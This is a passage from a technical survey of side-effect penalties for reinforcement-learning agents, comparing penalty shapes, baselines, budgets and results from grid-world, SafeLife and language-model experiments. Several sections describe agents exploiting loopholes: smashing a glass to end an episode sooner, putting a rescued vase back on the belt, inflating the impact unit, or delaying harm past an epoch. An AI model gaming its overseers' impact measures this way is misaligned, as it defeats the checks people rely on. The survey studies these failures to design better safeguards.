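| Levelling off | 8.6 | 0.13 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Linear | 20 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Quadratic | 40 | 4.1 | 0.37 | 1.25 |

No weight works for either penalty with a ceiling. The linear penalty works over a narrow range of weights, and the quadratic penalty over a wider one. If the job requires breaking 50 units, the linear penalty fails too, because protecting the spare unit requires a weight above 1.5, but the robot gives up the job at any weight above 1. The quadratic penalty still works with a weight between 0.15 and 0.2.

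A designer can keep most of this advantage and still limit the effect of sensor faults and remote disasters. One way is to let the penalty curve upward for a while and then continue in a straight line:

- up to 10 units: h + h²/10
- beyond 10 units: 3h − 10

The first unit of damage adds 1.1 to the penalty, and every unit from the eleventh on adds 3. The certain loss of 10 units now brings a penalty of 20, and the gamble brings an expected penalty of 29, so the agent avoids the gamble. The camera's false reading adds 0.3 per step, compared with 10 under the pure quadratic, and the one-in-a-billion disaster adds 0.003. Statisticians use a similar curve, the Huber loss, to keep a few outliers from dominating a fit.

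A drawback of the straight part is that it makes the agent risk-neutral about further damage. An agent that has already broken ten plates is indifferent between breaking ten more for certain and a 10% chance of breaking a hundred more.

### Convex penalties in trained agents

Most experiments on these shapes come from research on agents with several objectives. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) gave agents one score for the task and another for harm, passed each score through a curve and added the results. They call these curves concave utility functions, which are convex penalties when applied to losses.

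SEBA leaves the task score as it is and applies a quadratic penalty, h², to harm h. SFELLA gives a total of −h a penalty of e^h − 1 and reduces a positive total x to ln(x + 1), so large gains count for less than they would on a linear scale. Smith and colleagues compared SEBA and SFELLA with a plain sum and with a "thresholded" agent, which first brings harm to an acceptable level and only then pursues the task.

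The experiments used four small grid worlds. In two, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one on the way, but dropped bottles break in only one of these worlds. In the third, the agent can save time by leaving doors open, and in the fourth by pushing a box somewhere it can't be retrieved. A score hidden from the agents subtracts points for bottles left on the ground, open doors and a box against a wall. The table gives this score after 5,000 episodes of training, first with the harm signal at its original strength and then multiplied by 100.

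| World | Plain sum | SEBA | SFELLA | Thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 27.4 / 36.0 | 25.9 / 36.0 | 36.0 / 36.0 | 36.0 / 36.0 |
| Doors | 25.0 / 43.0 | 25.0 / 43.0 | 43.0 / 43.0 | 43.0 / 43.0 |
| Box | −4.0 / 40.0 | −4.0 / 40.0 | 4.4 / 40.0 | 40.0 / 40.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.7 / 43.6 | 43.7 / 43.6 | 43.6 / 39.4 | 43.6 / 37.8 |

At the original strength, the exponential curve clearly beats the plain sum in two worlds and does slightly better in a third. When the harm signal is multiplied by 100, the plain sum does at least as well as every other method in all four. For a linear penalty, this is the same as multiplying its weight by 100, so much of the curve's apparent benefit comes from weighting harm more heavily. We can't learn much else from these worlds, because an agent in them can do only a few units of damage. The benefit of a penalty that rises with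 each unit would be visible where an agent could do much more damage, such as in a room with a hundred plates.

SEBA performed poorly for a more specific reason. Smith and colleagues found that the harm scores in their worlds measured the change in harm at each step instead of the amount of harm present. Picking up a dropped bottle therefore scored +1, but SEBA's formula assumes scores of zero or below. Squaring turns +1 and −1 into the same penalty, so SEBA can penalize a repair as if it were damage. Checking that a damage signal measures total harm before squaring it would catch this problem.

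The results also support the worry that very steep penalties get in the way of learning. In the world with unbreakable bottles, multiplying the harm signal by 100 lowered SFELLA's average score during training from 28.0 to 18.7, while the plain sum's score fell only from 28.8 to 27.4. Flat stretches in the penalty also lowered scores in the world with breakable bottles. When Smith and colleagues rounded the harm signal before applying the SFELLA curve, the average score during training fell from 6.6 with fine rounding to 4.1 with rounding to whole units and 1.4 with rounding to the nearest hundred. In the world with unbreakable bottles, though, coarser rounding slightly improved the score.

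Despite the title, these experiments provide little evidence about gambles like the one above, because Smith and colleagues apply their curves to each objective's predicted total, which is already an average over chance events. By the earlier arithmetic, an agent built this way treats 10 units of harm for certain and a 10% chance of 100 units as equally bad. The curves do make it avoid sacrificing one objective for another.

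Another experiment by Smith and colleagues shows how an agent behaves at a ceiling, though the ceiling is on gains. The agent had to balance food and drink and could also collect gold. One version used MORE, a curve that levels off for gains, and the other used SFELLA, whose logarithm keeps rising. The researchers raised the gold's value sixteenfold. At the highest value, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold and the MORE agent only 40. Beyond a certain value, the MORE agent spent less time on gold as the gold became more valuable. Its curve was so flat that extra gold barely affected its choices, just as extra damage barely affects the choices of an agent whose penalty is saturated.

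In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) later tested whether language models respect curves like these when the curves are only described to them in text. They gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple management tasks lasting 100 steps and ran each task ten times per model. In one task, a model had to keep a level near a target. It earned one point for every unit it consumed. Once the level was more than 10 units off target, it lost ten points per unit of deviation at every step. A model that overshot by 100 units therefore earned about 100 points once but lost 1,000 at every step until the level came down.

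The models often did well for tens of steps, but in some runs they then began to consume more and more, or pursued one objective and neglected the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified these patterns by reading the logs, and they suspect that a tendency to repeat earlier outputs is part of the cause. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Nobody had trained either model on these rewards. A steep penalty influences an agent that optimizes it, but a model that only sees the penalty in its prompt may not be optimizing it.

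### Barrier functions

A barrier function is a penalty that grows without limit as damage approaches a set maximum. For a maximum of 20 plates, one choice is

−10 ln(1 − h/20)

The first plate adds 0.51 to the penalty, the eleventh adds 1.05 and the nineteenth adds 6.9. The twentieth makes the penalty infinite, so no task reward can make up for it. Because each plate adds more than the last, the agent has a reason to stop well before then.

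If a plan carries even a one-in-a-billion risk of breaking the twentieth plate, its expected penalty under this shape is infinite. In a realistic kitchen every plan carries some such risk, so every plan has the same infinite penalty and the barrier no longer ranks them. The formula also fails if an accident breaks 25 plates, because it then requires the logarithm of a negative number. A programmer who sees the resulting error will probably replace it with some large penalty, such as 1,000. This creates a ceiling, so breaking a twenty-sixth plate adds nothing to the penalty.

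Control engineers use a relaxed barrier, which switches to a quadratic curve shortly before the limit, so the penalty stays finite and keeps rising beyond it. But the designer loses the guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit, because a large enough task reward can now outweigh the penalty for any given amount of damage.

Robotics also uses the name for a control barrier function, which restricts the actions a robot may take instead of penalizing them (Ames and colleagues, "Control Barrier Functions," 2019). Put simply, the robot may use up only a fixed share of its remaining safety margin at each step. With a margin of 20 units and a share of one fifth, it may do 4 units of damage in the first step and 3.2 in the second, and it never reaches the limit. Like a hard budget, this rule allows no exceptions, however large the reward. It requires a reliable prediction of what each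 action will do, and it gives the robot no reason to do less damage than the rule allows.

### Ranking low impact above the task

A designer can also rule out any trade-off between damage and reward by using a lexicographic ordering, with low impact first and the task second. The agent then finds the plans with the least impact and, among those, picks the one that does the task best.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses such an ordering to design an AI assistant that accepts correction and shutdown. The assistant has five separate scores that reward, in order of priority, deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. The impact score is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. It averages the changes in a set of auxiliary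 scores, each between 0 and 1, so it has a ceiling of 1.

Nayebi adds the five scores with weights far enough apart that the sum behaves like an ordering. For impact and task, the condition is

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) · α₅

α₄ is the weight on low impact, and α₅ is the weight on the task. The task reward lies between −B and B, so two plans can differ by at most 2B. The smallest impact the measure can register is |c_min|. The condition therefore makes the smallest impact outweigh the largest possible gain on the task. If B is 50 and the smallest impact is 0.01, α₄ has to be more than 10,000 times α₅.

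The argument works only because the task reward has a limit. Without one, for any finite weight on impact, some task would be worth enough to outweigh it. The ceiling on the impact score does little harm as long as the agent has a plan with no impact, because it will choose that plan. But if every plan has the maximum impact of 1, the plans tie on impact and the task reward decides, so an omelette robot that must cook still smashes the wine glass.

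An agent with this ordering gives up useful work. In Nayebi's first theorem, the ideal assistant ends up with an impact penalty of exactly zero. A robot with this ordering therefore won't make an omelette if its impact measure counts broken eggs. It may do nothing in the sensitive surroundings that Lindner and colleagues describe, where almost every action changes something.

Very small impacts also cause a practical problem. If |c_min| is 10^−30, which is about what random auxiliary rewards gave for the first of a hundred vases, α₄ has to be about 10^32 times α₅, and rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic would erase the task reward. In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Nayebi suggests two fixes. One is to round every impact up to the next multiple of some step ε, so that no impact counts as less than ε. But with steps of 0.1, impacts of 0.01 and 0.1 both count as 0.1, so the agent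 can go from the first to the second with no added penalty. The other is to ignore impact up to a tolerance τ and penalize only the excess. That lets the robot break an egg or two, but it leaves any damage below τ unpenalized.

Earlier work on orderings also used tolerances. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard rule, which replaces the predicted score Q on a high-priority objective with min(τ, Q), where τ is a score that is good enough. Unlike a ceiling, which limits how much large damage counts, this rule removes differences between small amounts of damage. If Q is minus the expected damage and τ is −5, then damage of 2 and damage of 5 both count as 5, while damage of 50 still counts as 50.

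The thresholded agent in the grid worlds of Smith and colleagues followed a rule of this kind. With the task reward multiplied by 100, it still scored 36, 43 and 40 in the worlds with breakable bottles, doors and the box, where an agent using the plain sum scored about 16, 25 and −4. Its weakness was that, early in training, it sometimes stopped moving while carrying two breakable bottles, because each step might make it drop one and standing still kept the risk within the threshold. Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask a person for help in such cases. It would ask when the cautious rule forbids a plan that a plain sum would have chosen and leaves no other usable plan.

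Training such agents is harder than training on a single reward. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present learning methods, prove that they converge to the right ordering, and apply them to safety constraints. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the methods that came before theirs as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, on which most reinforcement learning relies, doesn't apply to these methods. Some also fail to reach the goal. A designer who wants a less strict rule can look for a smooth substitute, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that almost any rule for combining objectives has one. It is easier to learn, but it brings back some trade-off between damage and reward.

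### Matching the shape to the job

| Situation | Suitable shape | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The harm itself stops growing, or the ceiling is higher than anything the agent could gain | Clipped or levelling off | Protection beyond the ceiling, and caution about rare disasters |
| Each unit does the same harm however many came before | Linear | Any preference between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average |
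| Harm gets worse as it accumulates, and the measure is reliable | Linear plus quadratic | Useful work that carries a remote risk of disaster |
| Harm gets worse as it accumulates, but the measure is noisy | Convex at first, then straight | Extra caution about the very largest disasters |
| There is a firm limit, and the agent can predict its own damage well | Barrier | A sensible ranking of plans once the limit is passed, unless the barrier is relaxed |
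| The job needs no damage that the measure registers | Low impact ranked above a bounded task reward | Every job that does need some |

A linear penalty is a sensible default unless there is a strong reason to choose another shape. It has only one number to set, and the total penalty is the same whether the agent does the damage all at once or in pieces.

A designer who wants a ceiling to keep numbers small should consider capping the task reward instead of the penalty. If no plan can earn more than 50 points and each unit of damage subtracts 1 point, then any plan that causes more than 50 units of damage scores worse than doing nothing, provided that doing nothing has no penalty.

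## Carrying past damage forward in time

An agent acts many times, so a designer needs a rule for adding up the damage from separate actions. That rule determines whether the same measure can reach its ceiling once per episode or once per action. Suppose each broken vase counts as 1, the designer sets a limit of 3, and a robot breaks one vase with its first action and four with its second.

| Rule | First action, one vase | Second action, four vases | A later action, one more vase |
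|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the final total at 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Clip each action at 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Keep an unclipped running total | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Enforce a hard budget of 3 | allowed | forbidden | allowed |

With a clip on the final total, the second action adds a penalty of only 2 because the total stops at 3. With a clip on each action, the limit resets every time. The unclipped total has no limit. Under the hard budget, the robot may break two more vases without penalty after the first action, but it may not break four, whatever it would gain.

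The hard budget and the clip on the final total both depend on how many vases the robot has already broken. A learning agent has to observe that number to respond to it. If it can't observe the number, it learns a single average penalty for breaking a vase, which is too low early in an episode and too high once the total penalty has reached its ceiling.

The robot's incentive to do further damage also depends on whether the program subtracts the whole penalty at every step, as in Krakovna and colleagues' reward formula, or only the latest change in it. If it subtracts the whole penalty and the baseline is fixed, a saturated penalty takes the same amount off the reward at every step, and the robot can reduce the total only by finishing sooner. Suppose unreachability is at its maximum of 1, the weight is 0.5, and smashing a glass would end the episode two steps earlier. The robot then avoids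 1 point of penalty by smashing the glass, which gives it a reason to do more damage. If the program subtracts only changes, smashing the glass doesn't affect the penalty.

### Measuring each action from where the last one ended

Under a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized only once for the damage from each action. At the next step, that damage is part of the baseline, because it would still be there if the agent did nothing at that step.

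This changes the unreachability penalty. When the robot breaks its first vase, it can no longer reach the state with every vase intact, so the penalty is 1. At the next step, doing nothing would leave one vase broken and the others whole. If the robot breaks a second vase, it can't reach that state either, and the penalty is 1 again. The penalty would also be 1 if the second action broke four vases, because the measure still doesn't account for how many vases an action breaks. The ceiling therefore applies to each action separately. Breaking one vase and then four at once gives a total penalty of 2, while breaking the same five one at a time gives 5.

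This improves the omelette robot's behavior. At a weight of 5, smashing the wine glass in a separate action now adds another 5 points to the penalty, so the robot moves the glass aside. But if one sweep of the arm would both crack an egg and knock over the glass, knocking over the glass still adds nothing to the penalty.

The penalty for the job itself also grows. Cracking three eggs, beating them and frying them takes five irreversible actions, which lose the robot 25 of the omelette's 50 points. A robot that has to crack a dozen eggs one by one would lose 60 points on the eggs alone and decline the job, unless it could crack them all at once. As with scaled attainable utility preservation, the robot is penalized less if it combines damage into fewer actions.

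In the room with three vases, switching to the stepwise baseline does not change the relative reachability penalty for each new break. Each break makes the same configurations unreachable as before, so the penalties are still 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The switch therefore doesn't help a designer who thinks the penalties for breaking later vases are too small.

### Damage that arrives later

An agent can also start damage that becomes part of the baseline before it happens. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the simplest stepwise comparison shows no damage.

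The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what would happen if the agent did nothing from some point on. The program runs one simulation from the current state, with the vase in the air, and another from the baseline state, with the vase still in the agent's hand. The vase breaks in the first and stays intact in the second, so the agent gets the penalty when it lets go.

Rollouts don't give the agent a reason to undo what it has started. In Krakovna's main example, a car has to accelerate to reach its destination and then keeps its speed unless the agent acts. There is a red light further along the road, and a pedestrian is crossing. When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts a collision, so the agent gets the penalty for the collision immediately, whether or not it brakes later. From then on, the collision is the default outcome. With invented penalties of 10 for the collision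 and 1 for braking, the agent's total is 10 if it drives on and 11 if it brakes.

A baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start would fix this, because the car would still be parked and the pedestrian unhurt. But that baseline can lead an agent to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a vase toward a fall and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With this baseline and a discounted unreachability or relative reachability penalty, agents generally took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt, since the vase would have broken if they had done nothing. With the stepwise baseline, agents did not do this under any of the penalties tested.

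Krakovna suggests using the task reward to protect the task's results. If the agent earns a point for every step on which the vase is intact, it loses points by putting the vase back on the belt. Where a designer can't write such a reward, she proposes restarting the do-nothing baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. This hybrid works only if rewards are rare and come from the task itself, without extra points for progress. It still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end to catch delayed damage.

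A restart also resets a saturated penalty. If a robot earns a reward for each of ten deliveries, an unreachability penalty that reached its maximum during the first delivery starts again from zero for the second. After the first break in a delivery, further damage still adds no penalty until that delivery ends.

### A budget measured in paperclips

Under Turner's 2018 proposal for attainable utility preservation, a record of past damage determines whether the agent may continue working.

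The program divides every penalty by the impact unit times the budget N. At each time step, it re-estimates the unit as the penalty for using a device that makes one paperclip. An agent could shrink its other penalties by inflating the unit, so the program gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to inflate it. Turner also suggests using the smallest nonzero value of the unit found so far.

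The penalty for a plan is the sum of the scaled penalties for its actions. Suppose the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. To find the penalty for walking, the program compares what happens if the agent opens the door, walks and then waits with what happens if it opens the door and then waits. As with the stepwise baseline, each action counts once.

By Corollary 1, the agent never takes a single action with a scaled penalty above 1. But many smaller actions can add up to more than that if the agent makes a new plan after each one. In Turner's example, each press of a button carries a scaled penalty of 0.1, and the agent expects a press to yield 0.5 units of utility. The agent presses the button, and nothing happens. It then makes a new plan, in which the penalty for the last press no longer counts, and presses again. It can keep doing this as long as it is unlucky,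 or until it learns that the button doesn't work. After 30 failures it has accumulated a penalty of 3, though it would never have accepted a plan with that penalty at the outset.

Turner calls the problem "penalty permanence" and repairs it by subtracting past impacts from every plan except doing nothing. Let u be the plan's utility, C the scaled penalties for the actions still to come, and P the scaled penalties for actions already taken. The score is

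- u, if the agent does nothing from now on
- u − C − P, for any other plan

If the agent considers one press at a time, the first press scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. After one failure the next press scores 0.3, and after four failures it scores 0, no better than doing nothing. An agent that considers longer plans may persist somewhat longer, but once P reaches 1, doing nothing is at least as good as any active plan. Utility is at most 1 and C is never negative, so no active plan can score above 1 − P, while doing nothing scores at least 0.

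With a scaled penalty of 1/3 for each vase, the repair resembles a hard budget of three vases. Suppose the robot has broken one vase and is considering an action that would break two more. Without the repair, it would go ahead for any gain in utility above 2/3. The repair raises that threshold to 1, and no task offers a gain above 1.

The repair doesn't increase the penalty for breaking the next vase relative to working more carefully. P is the same for every active plan, so it cancels out when the agent compares two of them. For example, if a careful plan has a utility of 0.90 and a new penalty of 0.20, while a careless plan has a utility of 0.95 and a new penalty of 0.23, P doesn't affect which one the agent prefers.

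| Past impacts P | Careful plan | Careless plan | Doing nothing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0 | works carelessly |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | works carelessly |
| 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | works carelessly |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 0 | stops |

The careless plan leads by 0.02 in every row. As damage accumulates, the agent goes from careless work to no work, without a careful stage. At P = 0.71, only the careless plan still beats doing nothing. A designer who wants earlier damage to make an agent more careful needs a convex penalty on the running total.

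The count of past impacts resets to zero at the start of each epoch, a long period whose length the designer chooses. Turner suggests something like 100 years, far longer than the agent needs to plan ahead. With an epoch of one day, an agent could use up most of its allowance every day. He also notes that he hadn't ruled out an agent getting around the rule by delaying an impact until after the epoch ends.

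An agent that has stopped because its impact allowance is used up won't repair any damage. Suppose a robot has used up its allowance by knocking over a can of solvent, which is now spreading toward a carpet. Mopping up is an active plan, so past impacts count against it, and saving the carpet adds a further penalty because it changes what would otherwise happen. The robot therefore does nothing, and the solvent dissolves the carpet. Even with a fresh allowance, the robot would mop up only if that helped enough with its task. Somebody else has to be ready to clean up, or the designer has to give the robot a repair routine that this penalty doesn't cover.

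### A price or a limit

Krakovna and colleagues considered using a constraint instead of a penalty. They accept that constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but find them too inflexible as a general rule against side effects. In their example, a ban that prevents the agent from breaking eggs also prevents it from making an omelette.

That is a good argument against a ban but a weaker one against a budget, because a robot allowed three irreversible changes can break three eggs. However, the designer has to know the right number for each job. If the robot needs only one egg, it could also break two vases without exceeding its budget.

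One reply comes from constrained reinforcement learning, which trains agents to earn reward while keeping quantities such as damage within set limits. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, since it depends on the units of the reward and of the damage, and that its effect on the outcome is hard to predict. A limit of "at most three broken vases" directly states what the designer wants, but the designer would have to run the agent to find out whether a weight of 1.8 produces that result.

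The paper also notes that a limit can select compromises that no weighted sum selects. Suppose a robot has three plans:

| Plan | Vases broken | Task reward | Score with a linear penalty of weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 3 | 5 | 5 − 3λ |
| Destructive | 10 | 20 | 20 − 10λ |

The moderate plan beats idling only if λ is below 1.67, and it beats the destructive plan only if λ is above 2.14. No λ satisfies both conditions, so as a designer gradually lowers λ, the robot switches straight from idling to breaking ten vases. With a budget of three vases, the robot chooses the moderate plan. It also chooses that plan under a quadratic penalty of λh²/10 if λ is between about 1.65 and 5.56, so the example is stronger evidence against linear penalties than against penalties in general.

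Many methods enforce a limit by penalizing only the excess over it, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty such as the square of the excess generally matches the true limit exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. This is because the first bit of excess adds almost no penalty. If each unit of damage over the limit earns the robot 2 points and an excess of x is penalized by ρx², the robot's best choice is x = 1/ρ, which shrinks as ρ grows but never reaches zero. A penalty of ρx has a sharp corner at the limit and stops the robot there once ρ is above 2. According to the same paper, very large weights make learning noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

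A method called a "constraint" can still allow large violations. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study on heating and cooling a building, compares a fixed penalty with two alternatives. The first raises the penalty weight while the average violation exceeds a threshold, which limits the average but still allows large violations at single steps. The second uses a model to predict which actions will meet the requirement, and replaces any other action with one of those before the building carries it out. Only the second enforces the requirement at each step, and it depends on the model's predictions being right.

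A strict limit also needs a rule for what happens after a breach. An accident may break five vases when the budget was three, and the robot still has to act. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews two methods that include the remaining budget in what the agent observes. Sauté RL gives the agent a fixed penalty after a breach, so a large overrun brings the same penalty at that step as a slight one. A 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues makes the penalty proportional to the damage done, so worse violations still rank below milder ones. Under this method, the robot in the opening example would receive no penalty for its first vase and a penalty of 5λ when its second action takes it past the limit. The sudden jump is harder for a learning agent to predict, and damage below the limit goes unpenalized.

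When the unacceptable level of damage is known, a designer can combine a linear penalty with a hard budget. The penalty gives the robot a reason to spare the first vase, and the budget forbids it from breaking the fourth, so the penalty weight no longer has to be large enough to prevent the worst case by itself.

### Raising the weight after failures

Past damage can also affect an agent through the penalty weight. In the building study, the update is

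λ ← clip(λ + η(v − v_max), 0, λ_max)

Here v is the average violation over the latest round of training, v_max is the threshold, and η sets how fast the weight changes. With η at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, an average violation of 0.3 raises the weight by 0.1. Unlike Turner's past impacts, a higher weight increases the penalty for the next harm, and it can lead an agent to choose a careful plan over a careless one. The effect fades, however, because the weight falls whenever the average violation is below the threshold.

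Such a rule can have ceilings of its own. The clip stops the weight from rising above λ_max, however bad the violations become. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight after each action according to a loss between 0 and 1, so two failures that both reach a loss of 1 raise the weight equally, even if one did far more harm.

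## Testing an agent that has reached the ceiling

The calculations so far assume an agent that maximizes its score. Trained agents only approximate that, so a designer also has to watch what an agent does once its penalty can't rise any further. Published experiments cover some of this behavior.

### The box in the corner

The box world comes closest, because any push of the box brings unreachability to its maximum. Krakovna and colleagues reran it for the revised version of their paper, with more measures and a wider range of weights. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward for every action in every state. Each agent's share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over 9,000 episodes and stayed there for another 1,000. They tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they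 reported the weight that did best over the last 100 episodes.

The hidden performance score is scaled so that the detour counts as 1 and the short path, which leaves the box stuck in a corner, counts as 0. Agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored near 1 with all three baselines. Agents penalized using unreachability scored 0 with all three, the same as an agent with no penalty.

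That zero is unreachability's best result across weights that differ by a factor of 3,000. Tuning didn't help because no weight makes the detour score higher than the short path. Before any penalty, the short path is worth 45 points and the detour 43. With the stepwise baseline and no discounting, the agent loses β once on either path, for its one irreversible push, so the totals are 45 − β and 43 − β. With a fixed baseline, the agent loses β at every step after the push. The total penalty is then the same for both paths if they have the same number of steps left, and larger for the detour if it has more. A large enough weight makes it better to leave the box alone, but then the agent never reaches the goal.

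Reporting only the best weight makes the successes less informative than the failure, because a score near 1 doesn't show how many of the other seven weights would also have worked.

The experiment confirms that the unreachability penalty is insensitive to how much damage the agent does. But the unavoidable and avoidable harms happen in the same push, and the box is the only thing the agent can damage. Nothing later on either path gives the agent a reason to do more.

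### A good score from a penalty that did nothing

In the sushi world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching its goal. It can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish on the conveyor belt or knocks it off on the way.

The starting state is out of reach in this world whatever the agent does, so unreachability measured from that state stays at 1 throughout. The agent loses the same number of points on either route. It therefore behaved much like an agent with no penalty and left the dish alone. Krakovna and colleagues' summary table lists this combination as a pass. Relative reachability and attainable utility, measured from the same baseline, still varied with what the agent did. This gave the agent a reason to take the dish away, and both penalties scored 0.

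Judged only by pass marks, the dead penalty ranks above the two live ones. Krakovna and colleagues explain this result correctly, and they also report that an agent with no penalty scores 0.8 in the sushi world, 0.98 in the world with the vase on a belt, and 0 in the box world. An agent with no penalty therefore does well enough, or nearly so, in two of the three worlds. Those two worlds are designed to detect penalties that create bad incentives, and they do that well, but they can't show that a penalty protects anything.

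### The AUP sweeps

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five grid worlds. Depending on the world, the side effect was wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for finishing the task, and a score it couldn't see deducted 2 points for the side effect. Finishing without the side effect scored 1, doing nothing scored 0, and finishing with the side effect scored −1. The researchers averaged performance over 50 trials.

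They then varied the settings one at a time. In the crate world, side effects appeared as the penalty weight λ fell, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Low discount factors made the agent reluctant to move, because its attainable utilities then depended mostly on the squares next to it. Performance in the crate world peaked at a discount factor of about 0.996 and declined as the factor got closer to 1, where the attainable utilities took longer to learn. In the off-switch world, the version of AUP that learns without a model of the world left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, so it could not have passed all five worlds with a single λ. A version that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five at the default λ of 0.67.

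None of this shows how an agent behaves as damage grows. The hidden deduction is 2 no matter how bad the side effect is, so the test score also has a ceiling. Turner's next paper on the method lists "one side effect per level" among the features of such grid worlds. If the agent has nothing else to break, the test can't show that its penalty has stopped rising.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) raises a related objection to setting an agent's reward to zero after a violation: two violations then count no worse than one. Its agent estimates future reward and the number of future violations separately. A test of a penalty likewise needs to count damage separately from the task score, with no maximum on the count.

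### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a test with many more things an agent can break. It is a game on a grid where living cells survive, die and multiply by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Whether a cell lives depends on how many of its eight neighbors are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. Fragile green patterns lie in the way, and the agent earns nothing for them. The side-effect score compares the green cells after the episode with where they would have been had the agent done nothing, and it keeps rising as the agent disturbs more of them.

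Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differs from its starting state, refunded if the agent restores the cell. This penalty grows linearly and can't level off before the agent has changed the whole board. The table gives their results on levels without random elements, with work and damage as shares of the possible maximum. The ratios are calculated from their averages.

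| λ | Creating cells: work / damage | Damage per unit of work | Removing cells: work / damage | Damage per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.10 | 0.19 |

On the creation levels, raising λ from 1 to 1.5 cut both the damage and the work by 38%, so the agent became less active but no more careful. On the removal levels, the ratio of damage to work kept improving. Each row describes a single trained agent per task, and scores vary widely between levels, so small differences mean little.

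Removing the ceiling doesn't fix a penalty with a bad baseline. Some levels contain cells that keep spawning yellow neighbors at random, and the penalty counts each new yellow cell as a change. On removal levels of this kind, a λ of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the penalty gave the agent a reason to destroy them. When the task was only to reach an exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% and barely changed the damage to green patterns.

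In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought AUP to SafeLife with this reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/K) Σ |Q_k(s, a) − Q_k(s, ∅)|

The formula averages the changes over the K auxiliary rewards and doesn't divide by SCALE, so the penalty for a destructive action is no longer capped at λ, but it is still limited. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the study's discount factor of 0.97 keeps every attainable utility below about 33. At the default final weight of 0.1, the penalty for one action is then at most 3.3 points. A proof in the appendix gives a tighter limit for reversible changes. If the agent can get between two states in k steps in either direction, each attainable utility differs between them by at most (1 − 0.97^k)/0.03, which is 1 for one step and 8.8 for ten.

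The default agent had a single auxiliary reward, the output of a neural network that compresses the agent's view of the board into one number. On the task with random spawners, it earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty, and its side effects were 39% of that agent's. On the other three tasks, its side effects were between 28% and about 75% of the unpenalized agent's. It earned less reward than the unpenalized agent on one of these three, where the board held more green cells.

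The researchers also varied the final weight on the easiest creation task. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Final weight | Reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per 100 points of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 13.5 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | none earned |

The lightest penalty did best relative to the work done, although the side-effect score keeps falling as the weight increases. The heavier penalties mostly lowered the score by making the agent idle. An agent with eight auxiliary rewards did worse still. It earned 0.2 points and had a side-effect score of 1.27, so it had given up the task but still caused side effects. This surprised Turner and colleagues, since more auxiliary rewards had helped in the grid worlds.

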